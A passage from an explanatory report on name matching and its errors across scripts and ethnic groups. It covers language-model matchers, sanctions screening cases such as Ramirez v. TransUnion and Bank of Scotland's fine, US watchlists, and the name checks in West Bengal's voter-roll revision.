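Every model missed more matches in Devanagari than in the other script. Gemma missed few in either script only because it accepted most pairs, including most of the wrong ones. Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted for Indian languages, had a much smaller gap between scripts than Mistral-Small. The two models are the same size and belong to the same family, but they come from different versions.

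The miss rates are high partly because the task often required knowing facts about the person, such as that George Eliot was Mary Anne Evans. But the gap between scripts remained when the two names were similar. Among 154 pairs whose Latin spellings were more than 80% alike, Qwen missed 89.2% in Devanagari and 67.9% in Latin letters when the questions were in Marathi. A smaller test in Malayalam, another Indian script, produced a larger gap.

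One possible cause is how the models divide text. They read it in short pieces called tokens, which are usually smaller than the name parts used in token comparison. Qwen divided the average Devanagari name into 16.5 pieces and its usual Latin spelling into 5.7. The usual Latin spelling reliably improved the answers, but automatic romanisation didn't, even though it reduced the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 pieces. It often produced unfamiliar forms, such as "gamdhi" for Gandhi, so familiarity with the spelling may matter more than the number of pieces.

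Much of the gap comes from the threshold. Gopal and colleagues added a constant to Qwen's scores for Devanagari names, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. On 120 people not used to choose the constant, missed matches fell from 94.2% to 19.2%, while false matches rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. Qwen's scores already separated most true pairs from false ones, but its default threshold was far too high for that script.

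A model can do worse in one script without doing worse for one ethnic group. With Marathi questions, Qwen missed 90.6% of Devanagari pairs for people of Indian origin and 91.7% for everyone else. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

### Cultural associations

Language models also associate names with ethnic groups. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked models to infer the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina. The models were up to 84.7% accurate, compared with 68.2% for a standard method based on surname and address. Adding details such as party registration raised this to 86.7%. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* extends such inferences to religious sect in Lebanon and caste in India.

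A matcher built on a language model could therefore respond to a person's likely ethnicity even if neither record states it. This might reduce errors by helping the model apply the right naming customs. It might also cause false matches if the model treated a shared background as evidence that two people were the same. The ethnicity tests don't show which effect is stronger. No published test appears to report a language model's rates of missed and false matches on personal names by ethnic group.

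### The Federal Reserve study

The Federal Reserve working paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) reports that large language models produced 92% fewer false matches and 11% more true matches than the best spelling-based method. Smaller models produced 80% fewer false matches and the same increase in true ones. These figures are averages over thresholds from 80 to 95 out of 100.

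The four large models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro, and the researchers also tested a smaller model from each family. The baselines included Levenshtein, Jaro–Winkler and two token methods. The strongest baseline was a weighted combination of methods, used after expanding abbreviations such as "Ltd".

The test used 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists, but no names of people. All the entries came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, such as Germany, Spain and the United States. For each entry, the researchers prepared an identical copy, an unrelated entry and two near matches, one true and one false. GPT-4o helped write the near matches. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the true match was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the false one was "Mellot Insurance Corp."

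Allen and Hatfield left out individuals because the lists contain many phonetic transliterations of personal names, which they considered beyond the study's scope. They note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the lists. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how well the models would distinguish two people named Mohammed. The study gives no error rates by script or name origin, and reports only that the Mistral models did slightly better on entries from countries where English isn't the main language.

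Language models were also much slower. The large models took an average of three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while the spelling methods took about seven milliseconds. The researchers therefore built a cascade that used the weighted spelling score first. It rejected pairs scoring below 45, accepted those above 98 and sent only the rest to a language model. This reduced the average time to 99 seconds, or 49 with the fastest large model, with almost no change in accuracy.

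That shortcut could cause more trouble with personal names. Huang and Wong, the Mandarin and Cantonese forms of 黃, score about 44 if the software compares only the surnames. The cascade would reject the pair before it reached a language model, even if the model could recognize them as forms of the same name.

### Explicit rules for names

In 2025, OpenSanctions took a different approach with logic-v2, a matcher that uses written rules and large tables of names. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* explains that the developers considered embeddings good at finding possible matches but less suited to ruling out false ones. They also wanted to explain each result to a regulator, and pointing to embedding vectors would not be enough.

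The software first looks up each part of a name in tables drawn largely from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The tables cover more than 161,000 given and family names in 1.16 million spellings. One entry groups Abd al-Karim with Abdulkarim, the Turkish Abdülkerim and versions in Arabic, Cyrillic, Bengali, Chinese and other scripts. The software can match two spellings in the same entry even if they have no letters in common. It applies a stricter spelling comparison to any parts it can't match using the tables.

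Logic-v2 romanises names only from scripts where the developers consider the result reliable. For other scripts, it compares names in their original characters and relies on the tables to link them to Latin spellings. It also lists the reasons for its scores, such as a first name that matches and a last name that matches only partly, so an analyst can see which part of the name caused an alert. The developers can add a missing spelling without retraining a model.

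The tables help only with spellings they contain, so people whose names are rare in Wikidata may benefit less. The rules can also cause errors. When records label first and family names, logic-v2 compares first names only with first names and family names only with family names. This prevents some false matches, but it could miss a match for Yao Ming if one office had entered his names in the wrong boxes. OpenSanctions says logic-v2 reduces false matches and works better across scripts, but it gives no measured error rates, overall or by group. The benchmark by Smith and colleagues doesn't provide them either, because it tested the older matcher.

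OpenSanctions has since begun using language models to find duplicate records in its own database. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a decision and another checks for reasons to reject it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two records for a Chinese politician had the same name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity. The second model flagged a conflict because one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation and the other in the Gansu delegation.

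Such details could be especially useful for people with common names, but they are easier to find for politicians than for ordinary bank customers. A bank's own notes on its customers might supply them, but the notes can contain staff opinions, and OpenSanctions warns that a model reading them could amplify their bias.

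## False alerts and missed names in watchlist and sanctions screening

According to OpenSanctions, software that screens bank customers against a sanctions list may have only a name and perhaps a country of residence to go on, yet the rules oblige banks to investigate even vague matches. Most of the resulting alerts are false, and they lead banks to delay or turn away people whose names resemble those on the list. The software can still miss listed people if their names are spelled in a way it isn't designed to handle.

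### From list entry to decision

Sanctions lists name people and organisations that businesses may not deal with. The main US list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and includes terrorists and drug traffickers. An entry may give aliases, addresses, a date of birth and passport details as well as the main name, though some entries lack several of these.

Suppose Mohammad Rafiqul Islam Mondal, the invented man from Bangladesh, applies for a bank account, and the list includes a different man with the alias Rafiqul Islam. The software compares the applicant's name with every name and alias on the list, or only with those left after filtering by a detail such as country. His name contains both parts of the alias, so a token comparison that ignores unmatched parts gives a perfect score, and the software raises an alert. Many systems combine several comparators.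 For example, Allen and Hatfield note that OFAC's own search tool uses edit distance, Jaro–Winkler and a sound code.

An analyst then looks for details that distinguish the two men. If the listed man was born in 1958 and the applicant in 1988, the analyst clears the alert and the bank opens the account. If the list entry has no date of birth, the analyst may have to ask for more documents while the applicant waits. If the details agree, the bank refuses or freezes the account and reports the match. The bank checks payments in a similar way, then releases or blocks the money.

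Each alias adds another comparison. In the earlier example of a list of 10,000 people, software that wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of names had nearly a one in ten chance of flagging an innocent person. If each listed person had three aliases, there would be 40,000 comparisons and the chance would rise to about one in three, or somewhat less if the aliases resembled each other. But without aliases, the software would miss listed people who use another name.

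### Why penalties lead to loose matching

British authorities can fine a bank for handling a sanctioned person's money even if the bank didn't know who the customer was. A false alert usually just takes some of an analyst's time and may annoy a customer. Suppose a missed match costs the bank £160,000, the size of the British penalty described below, and a review costs £10. The bank could then review up to 16,000 more false alerts to prevent one miss without losing money. Many misses never lead to a fine, but even if only one in ten did, the figure would be 1,600. This calculation leaves out the time and opportunities that innocent customers lose.

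Listed people are so rare that even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts. A bank's software could miss 5% of the listed people in each of two customer groups but flag innocent customers more often in one group than in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Listed people | 25 | 25 |
| True alerts | about 24 | about 24 |
| False alert rate (of unlisted customers) | 0.1% | 1% |
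| False alerts | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 4.5% | 0.5% |

An innocent customer in Group B is ten times as likely to trigger an alert as one in Group A, and Group B accounts for 91% of all alerts. An audit that checked only for missed matches would find no disparity between the groups. At ten minutes each, Group B's false alerts take 833 hours to review, compared with 83 for Group A. Analysts see about 210 false alerts for every true one in Group B, and may become too quick to clear that group's alerts.

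The bank could require a closer match for Group B, but it would then miss more listed people. If the missed match rate rose from 5% to 20%, the bank would miss five of the group's 25 listed people instead of one or two. It has little reason to take that risk, because it could be fined for each person it misses.

The tenfold gap in this example is invented. Banks and regulators don't appear to publish false alert rates by ethnic or linguistic group, so the size of any real gap is unknown. OpenSanctions blames strict compliance rules for many false alerts but gives no rates. The test on fictional bank customers described earlier gives some evidence of a gap in missed matches, because the spelling comparison did much worse on Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling than on names with typing errors.

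### Sergio Ramirez and TransUnion

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. After they agreed on a price, the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit reporting agencies, had put an alert on the first page of his report that his name matched one on the OFAC list. The salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

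The alert referred to two listed men, whose details appear in the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a federal appeals court ruling.

| | Name | Born |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sergio L. Ramirez | 1976 |
| Listed man | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | 22 November 1951 |
| Listed man | Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera | 14 January, 1960s (last digit of year missing) |

TransUnion's supplier, Accuity, compared only first and last names. It evidently ignored the listed men's second surnames, Aguirre and Rivera, which would have helped to distinguish them from Ramirez. The men's birth dates would have ruled him out, even though one was incomplete. TransUnion had printed both dates on his credit report, along with his own year of birth.

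For tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one detail besides the name to match, such as an address or date of birth. It didn't do so for the OFAC list because it believed that, since Accuity stored the data, the alerts fell outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The Act requires agencies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in their reports.

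TransUnion had already lost a similar case. Sandra Cortez sued in 2005 after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. A jury awarded her $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. Another appeals court upheld the verdict in August 2010, noting that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. That October, OFAC officials told TransUnion that they were still hearing from people harmed by its false alerts.

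After the Cortez case, TransUnion began to require an exact match on first and last names, instead of also accepting similar names such as Cortez and Cortes. This and other changes reduced its false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. The Ninth Circuit doesn't define the rate, but it is probably the share of people checked who received a false alert. It can't be the share of alerts that were false, because TransUnion couldn't show that any alert was correct. On that reading, a million credit checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts. Exact matching would also miss any listed person whose name was spelled differently.

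Ramirez struggled to get his alert removed. TransUnion's staff repeatedly told him by phone that his report had no alert, and the copy they mailed him left it out. A separate letter called him a "potential match" but didn't explain how to dispute the match. He cancelled a family trip to Mexico. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

In 2012, Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people TransUnion had sent a similar letter between January and July 2011. All of them had asked for their credit report, so the class excludes people who received a false alert but never requested their report. A jury awarded each member $7,337, a total of about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

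The Supreme Court overturned that award 5–4 in June 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the majority held that people can sue for damages in federal court only if they suffered concrete harm. TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors, and the Court allowed those members to sue over the inaccurate matching. The other 6,332 couldn't, because no outside business had received their reports during those seven months. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters. In a dissent quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that TransUnion's conduct was just the kind that had "long merited legal redress".

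The ruling restricted who could sue but did not approve name-only matching. TransUnion later settled for $9 million. In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California estimated that 1,939 people would receive more than $2,200 each. They included some of the 6,332 people who could claim by showing that an outside business had received their alert.

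The case shows how a name-only search can harm someone whose other details plainly don't match. The class figures aren't broken down by ethnicity, so they don't show whether Hispanic people received more false alerts than others.

### The US opinion on name-only matching

In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued an advisory opinion that did consider differences between groups. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) advised that credit agencies and companies that run background checks on tenants and job applicants break the law if they link information to a person solely because the first and last names are the same or similar.

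The CFPB considered mistakes more likely for Hispanic, Asian and Black people because their surnames are less varied. In the 2010 census, it took 319 surnames to cover a quarter of non-Hispanic white people, compared with 26 for Hispanic people. The CFPB also cited an estimate that more than 25,000 Americans share each of the names Maria Garcia, Maria Rodriguez, Maria Hernandez and Maria Martinez.

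This reasoning is plausible, but the CFPB inferred the risk from census data and didn't measure error rates. For sanctions screening, the risk also depends on whose names are on the list. More than 30,000 Americans are called James Smith, but they won't trigger false alerts unless the list includes a similar name. The number of false alerts also depends on how common a listed name is, and one listed Maria Garcia could cause 25,000. The original names on the US lists are most often Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, so people with names from those languages may face a higher risk than American surname frequencies suggest.

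Adding a date of birth removes most false matches, but not all. If 25,000 women called Maria Garcia had birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, each would have a better than even chance of sharing hers with at least one other. The CFPB pointed to its 2019 settlement with a company that had matched criminal records to job applicants by name and either date of birth or address. According to the Federal Register (2021), companies may often need several details besides the name.

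The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it was cutting back enforcement and would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) that the withdrawal is a major rule. By law, a major rule can't take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it. The Senate didn't receive this one until 27 October 2025, so that period would have ended in late December. The National Consumer Law Center's online library lists the CFPB opinion as withdrawn.

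The withdrawal didn't change the FCRA or overturn the Cortez ruling, so a credit agency that matches on names alone still risks being sued. Even when it was in force, the opinion applied only to companies that compile reports on people, not to banks screening their own customers or to governments checking air passengers.

### A Russian name that the software missed

Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 after the bank's sanctions software failed to flag a sanctioned customer. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the customer used a British passport to open an account on 6 February 2023 at Halifax, a division of the bank. Compared with the UK sanctions list, the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The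 changed letters were common variations in converting Russian names to English.

OFSI didn't publish the customer's name or the two spellings. Financial Reporter's *Bank of Scotland fined £160,000 for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* cites a person familiar with the matter who identified the customer as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former senior Russian government figure. The scores below are for Dmitry Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov on the list and Dmitrii Ovsiannikov on the passport, the spelling that the international passport standard produces. These spellings are a guess, but they fit OFSI's description.

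| Names compared | Levenshtein similarity |
|---|---|
| Dmitry / Dmitrii | 0.71 |
| Ovsyannikov / Ovsiannikov | 0.91 |
| Forename and surname together | 0.84 |
| Full names, with the middle name on the list only | 0.56 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the software would find the match if it ignored the missing middle name, but not if it compared the full names. Lowering the threshold to 0.56 would also catch the match, but would flag many unrelated people.

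Another check did raise an alert on 7 February, when the bank's search for politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public positions, and those close to them) found the passport spelling on a commercial list. The bank used no such list for its sanctions screening. A reviewer took up the alert on 20 February and learned from a media search that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that Britain and the EU had both lifted them. Only the EU had. The bank hadn't explicitly told staff to refer every possible sanctions case to specialists.

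The account stayed open until 24 February, when an investigation of a related account revealed who the customer was. Of the £76,000 paid into it, £75,000 arrived after the review began. In all, the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000 and halved it because the bank had reported the breach promptly. The final fine of £160,000 was about twice the value of the payments.

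OFSI attributed the missed alert to two weaknesses. The software didn't treat the alternative letters as equivalent, and the bank hadn't added enough known spellings to the list. OFSI thought that fixing either weakness might have prevented the miss, and neither fix would have required lowering the threshold for every customer.

The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, used the fine to remind law firms of the importance of fuzzy matching, which accepts names that are similar but not identical (*Sanctions enforcement update*, 2026). A firm that responds simply by lowering its match threshold will also flag more innocent people. A single case can't show how often screening software misses Russian names.

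### Misidentified air travellers

The US government also checks travellers' names against its terrorist watchlist. In 2006, GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* found that most misidentifications happened because a traveller's name resembled one on the list. These mistakes caused delays and other problems, probably for only a small percentage of the people screened, though the exact number was unknown. Agencies could clear some people by comparing birth dates, but GAO found that they didn't track these cases. The findings are 20 years old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the checks are today.

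More recent figures count complaints rather than mistakes. Travellers who believe officials wrongly delayed them, refused them boarding or singled them out for extra screening can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* notes that they can also file a freedom of information request or a lawsuit.

"U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens, submitted about 20,000 inquiries to the programme between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 of them, or about 1.5%, related to the terrorist watchlist. Most of the inquiries had other causes, such as random selection for extra screening. The number of false matches could be higher or lower than 289, because that count may include people who really were on the list and it leaves out misidentified travellers who never complained.

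The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a threat* found that the complaints process doesn't give travellers information or help they can act on. It also found that the government lacks the safeguards needed to prevent potential discrimination in screening. But these findings don't measure how often the checks misidentify travellers from different groups.

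## Name checks on voter rolls in India and the United States

A voter often needs the software to find a match, unlike an innocent traveller checked against a watchlist. In West Bengal, an Indian state with about 70 million voters, the election authority recently checked people against a roll from 2002 and treated differences in spelling as grounds for a hearing. Georgia, in the United States, used to hold up voter applications if the name didn't exactly match another government record. In both places, people could lose their vote because of a missed match. With Crosscheck, an American search for duplicate registrations, the risk to voters came from false matches.

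### How West Bengal checked its voters

In late 2025, the Election Commission of India began a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls in 12 states and territories, using rolls from 2002 to 2004 as the baseline. The Commission promised that people who could find themselves or a relative on the old roll wouldn't need documents. Everyone else would have to prove their eligibility. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, reports that local officials called booth-level officers took paper forms to voters' homes, looked for the right entry on the old roll and typed the details into an app.

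West Bengal's 2002 roll was on paper and mostly in Bengali. The Reporters' Collective later found that the Commission had digitised it and used software to convert the names to English and compare them with those on the new forms. A name could change when a computer misread a letter, when the software spelled it differently in English than the family did, or when an officer mistyped it. A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60%.

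When the Commission published a draft roll on 16 December, the software had found no link to the 2002 roll for about 3.2 million people, though some of them were on the paper version. On 29 December, the state's election office acknowledged "sporadic errors" in the conversion and allowed officers to excuse these voters from a hearing if the officers found their entries by hand.

The software also checked people who did have a link, looking for what the Commission called logical discrepancies. It flagged a voter if:

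- the relative's name on the form differed from the name on the old roll
- the voter's recorded gender didn't fit the voter's name
- more than six voters claimed the same ancestor
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older

Other accounts give different age limits. The Reporters' Collective found no public manual, so it isn't clear whether the rules changed or officials described them differently. The number of people flagged also changed, from 13.1 million in mid-December to 9.5 million by 2 January, but a Supreme Court order of 19 January, summarised by SCC Online, put it at about 13.6 million.

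The name check tested links that people had already chosen on the old roll, so most links were probably right before the software compared the names. If 99% were right, a surname disagreement would lower the probability of a true link to 91% under the weights from Beatriz's example. For people whose surnames agree in only 45% of true pairs, the correct figure would be 98%. A mismatch was therefore weak evidence that a link was false, though it was still a good reason to look at the paper roll.

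### Xalxo, Roy and the missing Kumar

Most Oraon families with the surname Xalxo spell it that way in English. The Bengali roll lists the same surname in letters that the software converted to Khalkho. Neither record contains a mistake, but the software flagged the difference.

The Bengali surname রায় becomes Ray in English when converted letter by letter, but many families spell it Roy. Similarly, দত্ত can be Dutta or Datta because families choose different letters for its first vowel, which isn't written in Bengali script.

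The name Kumar causes a different problem. At a hearing on 9 February 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of India's Supreme Court pointed out that Bengali households use Kumar as a middle name, and that the software was flagging people when one record omitted it, as when Tapan Kumar Roy appeared elsewhere as Tapan Roy. Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* reports that he called the tools "very restrictive".

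The table shows how two of the comparators described earlier would score these pairs and some others that officials and journalists reported.

| Pair | Why the names differ | Levenshtein | Jaro–Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy / Ray | Romanisation | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Dutta / Datta | Romanisation | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Xalxo / Khalkho | Romanisation | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Tapan Kumar Roy / Tapan Roy | Dropped middle name | 0.60 | 0.92 |
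| Chattopadhyay / Chatterjee | Two forms of one surname | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Sheikh / Sk | Abbreviation | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mohammed / Md | Abbreviation | 0.25 | 0.59 |

The Commission's software seems to have allowed little or no variation in names. The Reporters' Collective describes a basic comparison that would flag "B. N. Rao" and "Bhanu Nath Rao" as a mismatch. A Jaro–Winkler threshold of 0.8 would have accepted the variants of Roy, Dutta and Tapan Roy, but not those of Xalxo or the abbreviations, which need a table of equivalent names. In West Bengal, Md and Sk are abbreviations used mainly by Muslims, and Xalxo is a tribal surname. A looser threshold alone would therefore have helped voters named Roy or Dutta more than those named Sheikh or Xalxo.

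The Wire, an Indian news site, found several people whose only discrepancy was Md for Mohammed or Sk for Sheikh. It also reports that parts of Muslim names, such as Begum and Khatun, appear on some documents but not others. In the hills of northern Bengal, the software had trouble with Gorkha names such as Tshering, which some records spell Shering. It also had trouble with people who switch between the clan names Subba and Limbu, which no spelling formula could link.

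### Separating the name rule from the others

The Wire gives a breakdown for a slightly lower total of 13.4 million flagged voters.

| Reason for the flag | People |
|---|---|
| Father's name didn't match | 8.5 million |
| More than six children linked to one person | 2.36 million |
| Age anomaly, labelled "Elector Age > 45" | 1.93 million |
| Gender didn't match | 1.29 million |
| Parent less than 15 years older | 1.08 million |

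These figures add up to 15.2 million, so some people were flagged under more than one rule. About 63% of the flagged voters had a mismatch in the father's name. The other 37%, or 4.9 million people, had only other kinds of flags. Since the gender rule compares the voter's gender with the name, names may have contributed to flags for as many as 9.8 million people.

Shyam Divan, a lawyer opposing the Commission's methods, told the Supreme Court that more than half of the cases came from minor spelling variations. The Wire's breakdown makes his claim plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a mismatch in the father's name can also mean the voter chose the wrong man on the old roll.

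Digitisation errors could also trigger the age rules. The software flagged the Nobel laureate Amartya Sen because his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than him. According to The Wire, the software had apparently misread the Bengali digit for 4, which looks like an 8.

The rules about families would have produced gaps between groups even if every name had matched. Across West Bengal's districts, The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between the Muslim share of the population and the share of voters flagged for family size. Flags under the rule about young parents had a correlation of 0.64 with the presence of Scheduled Tribes, the official term for India's recognised tribal communities. Mismatches in the father's name were most common in the Gorkha and tribal districts of the north and in Malda and Uttar Dinajpur, which have large Muslim populations. These district averages suggest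 that no single rule explains the differences between communities, though they can't show which individuals the software flagged.

### From 13.6 million flags to 2.7 million exclusions

Reports on the revision often mix up several totals.

| Total | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged for logical discrepancies | about 13.6 million |
| Under adjudication | about 6 million |
| Found eligible after adjudication | about 3.3 million |
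| Found ineligible after adjudication | about 2.7 million |
| Removed from the roll for all reasons | about 9.1 million |

Officials deleted most of the 9.1 million voters for reasons unrelated to logical discrepancies. They recorded nearly 6.5 million as dead, moved away, absent or registered twice, according to an opinion article in The Wire. If everyone under adjudication came from the group flagged for discrepancies, about 44% of flagged voters went to adjudication and about 20% were deleted from the roll.

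By 24 January, officials had prepared more than 15 million hearing notices, including those for people with no link to the 2002 roll. They had delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million voters had attended a hearing. When the Commission published its final roll on 28 February, millions of voters were still marked "under adjudication". The Supreme Court had already asked for about 600 serving and former district judges to take over these cases, and the judges had until early April to finish. Many judges gave perfunctory reasons for their decisions or none at all.

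Names were compared again during adjudication, this time by people and between a voter's own documents. The opinion article recounts local press reports about excluded voters, including Maqbul Sheikh, whose name appeared as Shekh Mokbul on some papers, and Anil Mukherjee, whose university certificate gave his surname as Mukhopadhyay. Shikha Sen's school-leaving certificate gave her name before marriage, Shikha Dasgupta. The reports don't establish why the judges excluded each person, though the human reviewers in the Texas study did give too much weight to names.

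The totals don't show how many of the 2.7 million exclusions began with a name mismatch. If the name rule's share stayed at 63% throughout, the number would be about 1.7 million, but the share could easily have changed. Officers who knew a family could resolve a mismatch between Md and Mohammed in seconds, but a claim that seven people had the same father might require more evidence.

### Muslim and Hindu voters in six constituencies

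Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, digitised the rolls of six constituencies, which listed about 1.28 million voters. It found that 42.2% of Muslim voters were under adjudication, compared with 3.5% of Hindu voters. The row for Bhabanipur and Ballygunge below is calculated from Alt News's totals and its finding that Muslims there were 3.1 times as likely as Hindus to be under adjudication.

| Constituency | Muslim share of voters | Muslims under adjudication | Hindus under adjudication |
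|---|---|---|---|
| Samserganj | 82% | 55.1% | 2.3% |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Bhabanipur and Ballygunge | about 39% | about 19% | about 6% |
| All six | 51.7% | 42.2% | 3.5% |

The gap is far too large for chance to explain, but the six seats aren't typical of West Bengal. About 24% of their voters were under adjudication, compared with roughly 8.5% statewide, so the overall ratio of 12 to 1 isn't a reliable estimate for the state.

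Alt News also had to infer each voter's religion from their name, and it gave each classification a confidence score. Names containing Md or Sk are easy to classify as Muslim and also likely to cause a mismatch, so the figures may describe people with recognisably Muslim names better than Muslims as a whole.

Muslim voters in Samserganj were five times as likely to be under adjudication as those in Baharampur, which is in the same district and went through the same process with the same software. Names alone can't easily explain this difference. Something else probably varied too, such as the quality of the digitised roll, family size, how carefully people filled in forms, or how readily local officers cleared flags. Baharampur was also the only one of the six seats that the BJP, India's governing party, won in 2021. Alt News points this out but doesn't claim to know of any intent behind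 the difference.

These percentages show how often the software flagged people, not how often it was wrong. A flag is an error if the voter is eligible, but correct if the person claimed a stranger as a father. To compare error rates, researchers would need to know, for each religion, how many of the people flagged and how many of the people passed were eligible. Alt News didn't have that information, and its figures combine the name rule with the rules on age and family size.

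### The Commission's defence

The Commission told the Supreme Court that "there is no automated generation of notices" and that registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". It had also presented the rules as the same for every community. To justify the family-size rule, it cited extreme cases, including one in which 389 voters had linked themselves to the same person.

The officers described a different process to The Reporters' Collective. Two of them said they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people split 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, they would have about 29 seconds for each one. A senior official said picking out the minor discrepancies was nearly impossible at that volume.

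Officers also had reasons not to use their discretion. One booth-level officer sent notices to everyone with a discrepancy, even of a single syllable, because he didn't want to take the risk. An officer who wrongly cleared a voter could get into trouble, much as a bank can be fined for missing a sanctioned customer, while an unnecessary hearing cost the voter a day's wages. Another officer thought half the people summoned in his area could have stayed home if the Commission had let him decide.

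An exact comparison can affect people unequally even when it is applied to everyone. In November 2025, the Commission told the Court that a related program, used to find duplicate voters, varied in accuracy and that many suspected duplicates were different people. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission switched that program back on eight days later.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

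The Court has repeatedly changed the procedure but has not ruled on the rules themselves. In January, it ordered officials to display flagged voters' names in public places, let representatives attend hearings, and give receipts for documents. In February, it allowed an extra week and left final decisions to registration officers, then brought in the judges.

By mid-April, voting was days away and the judges had finished deciding the cases. Justice Bagchi said that, in the circumstances, getting 70% of the decisions right would be a good achievement. At that rate, 1.8 million of the 6 million decisions would be wrong, some of which would have kept ineligible people on the roll. The Court refused to let excluded people vote while their appeals were pending. But a written order on 16 April allowed them to vote in the first phase if they won their appeals by 21 April, or in the second phase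 if they won by 27 April.

The court has not yet decided whether the logical discrepancy category is legal. The court reporter Roy writes in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* that on 28 October the judges said they had allowed it in West Bengal only as an interim measure. According to Jain (2026), in *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*, they also asked how someone already on the old roll could be a "logical discrepancy".

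### Appeals by excluded voters

By 7 August, tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals. They put or kept the voter on the roll in 75,443 of them, or 91%, according to official figures that a member of parliament obtained and Chatterjee reported in *West Bengal SIR*. One successful appellant was Mohtab Sheikh, a Congress party candidate who couldn't file his nomination papers until a tribunal restored him to the roll. The tribunal found an inconsistency in his father's details but no valid reason to exclude him.

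Reports disagree about who filed the appeals, which totaled about 3.8 million. Chatterjee attributes them all to excluded voters. But in late August, the Supreme Court heard that 81% of the appeals sought to remove people from the roll and only about 700,000 came from excluded voters (Hindustan Times, *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion*, 2026). Jain's *West Bengal SIR* (2026) reported nearly the same share from that hearing.

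In its next affidavit, the Commission counted 3,820,683 appeals but didn't divide them by type (The New Indian Express, *Bengal SIR*, 2026). A few days later, it told the Court that excluded voters had filed 2.2 million and that 1.6 million challenged someone's inclusion (Jain, *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*, 2026; a lakh is 100,000).

New appeals can't explain the change, because the total rose by only about 20,000 between August and November, to 3.83 million, while the number from excluded voters apparently tripled. The later breakdown is more credible because the Commission supplied it after the Court asked for one. Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026) gives the same breakdown in more detail, with 2.221 million appeals for restoration and 1.610 million against inclusions.

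The 91% success rate suggests that adjudication excluded many eligible people, but it comes from about 2% of the appeals. If the rate held for all 2.2 million appeals by excluded voters, about 2 million would succeed. The true number could be much lower, because voters with strong documents or good lawyers may have had their cases heard first. A successful appeal also doesn't show that a name caused the exclusion.

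By late November, roughly eight months after the Court ordered the creation of the 19 tribunals, they had decided about 100,000 appeals. At that pace, deciding the appeals by excluded voters alone would take about 14 more years.

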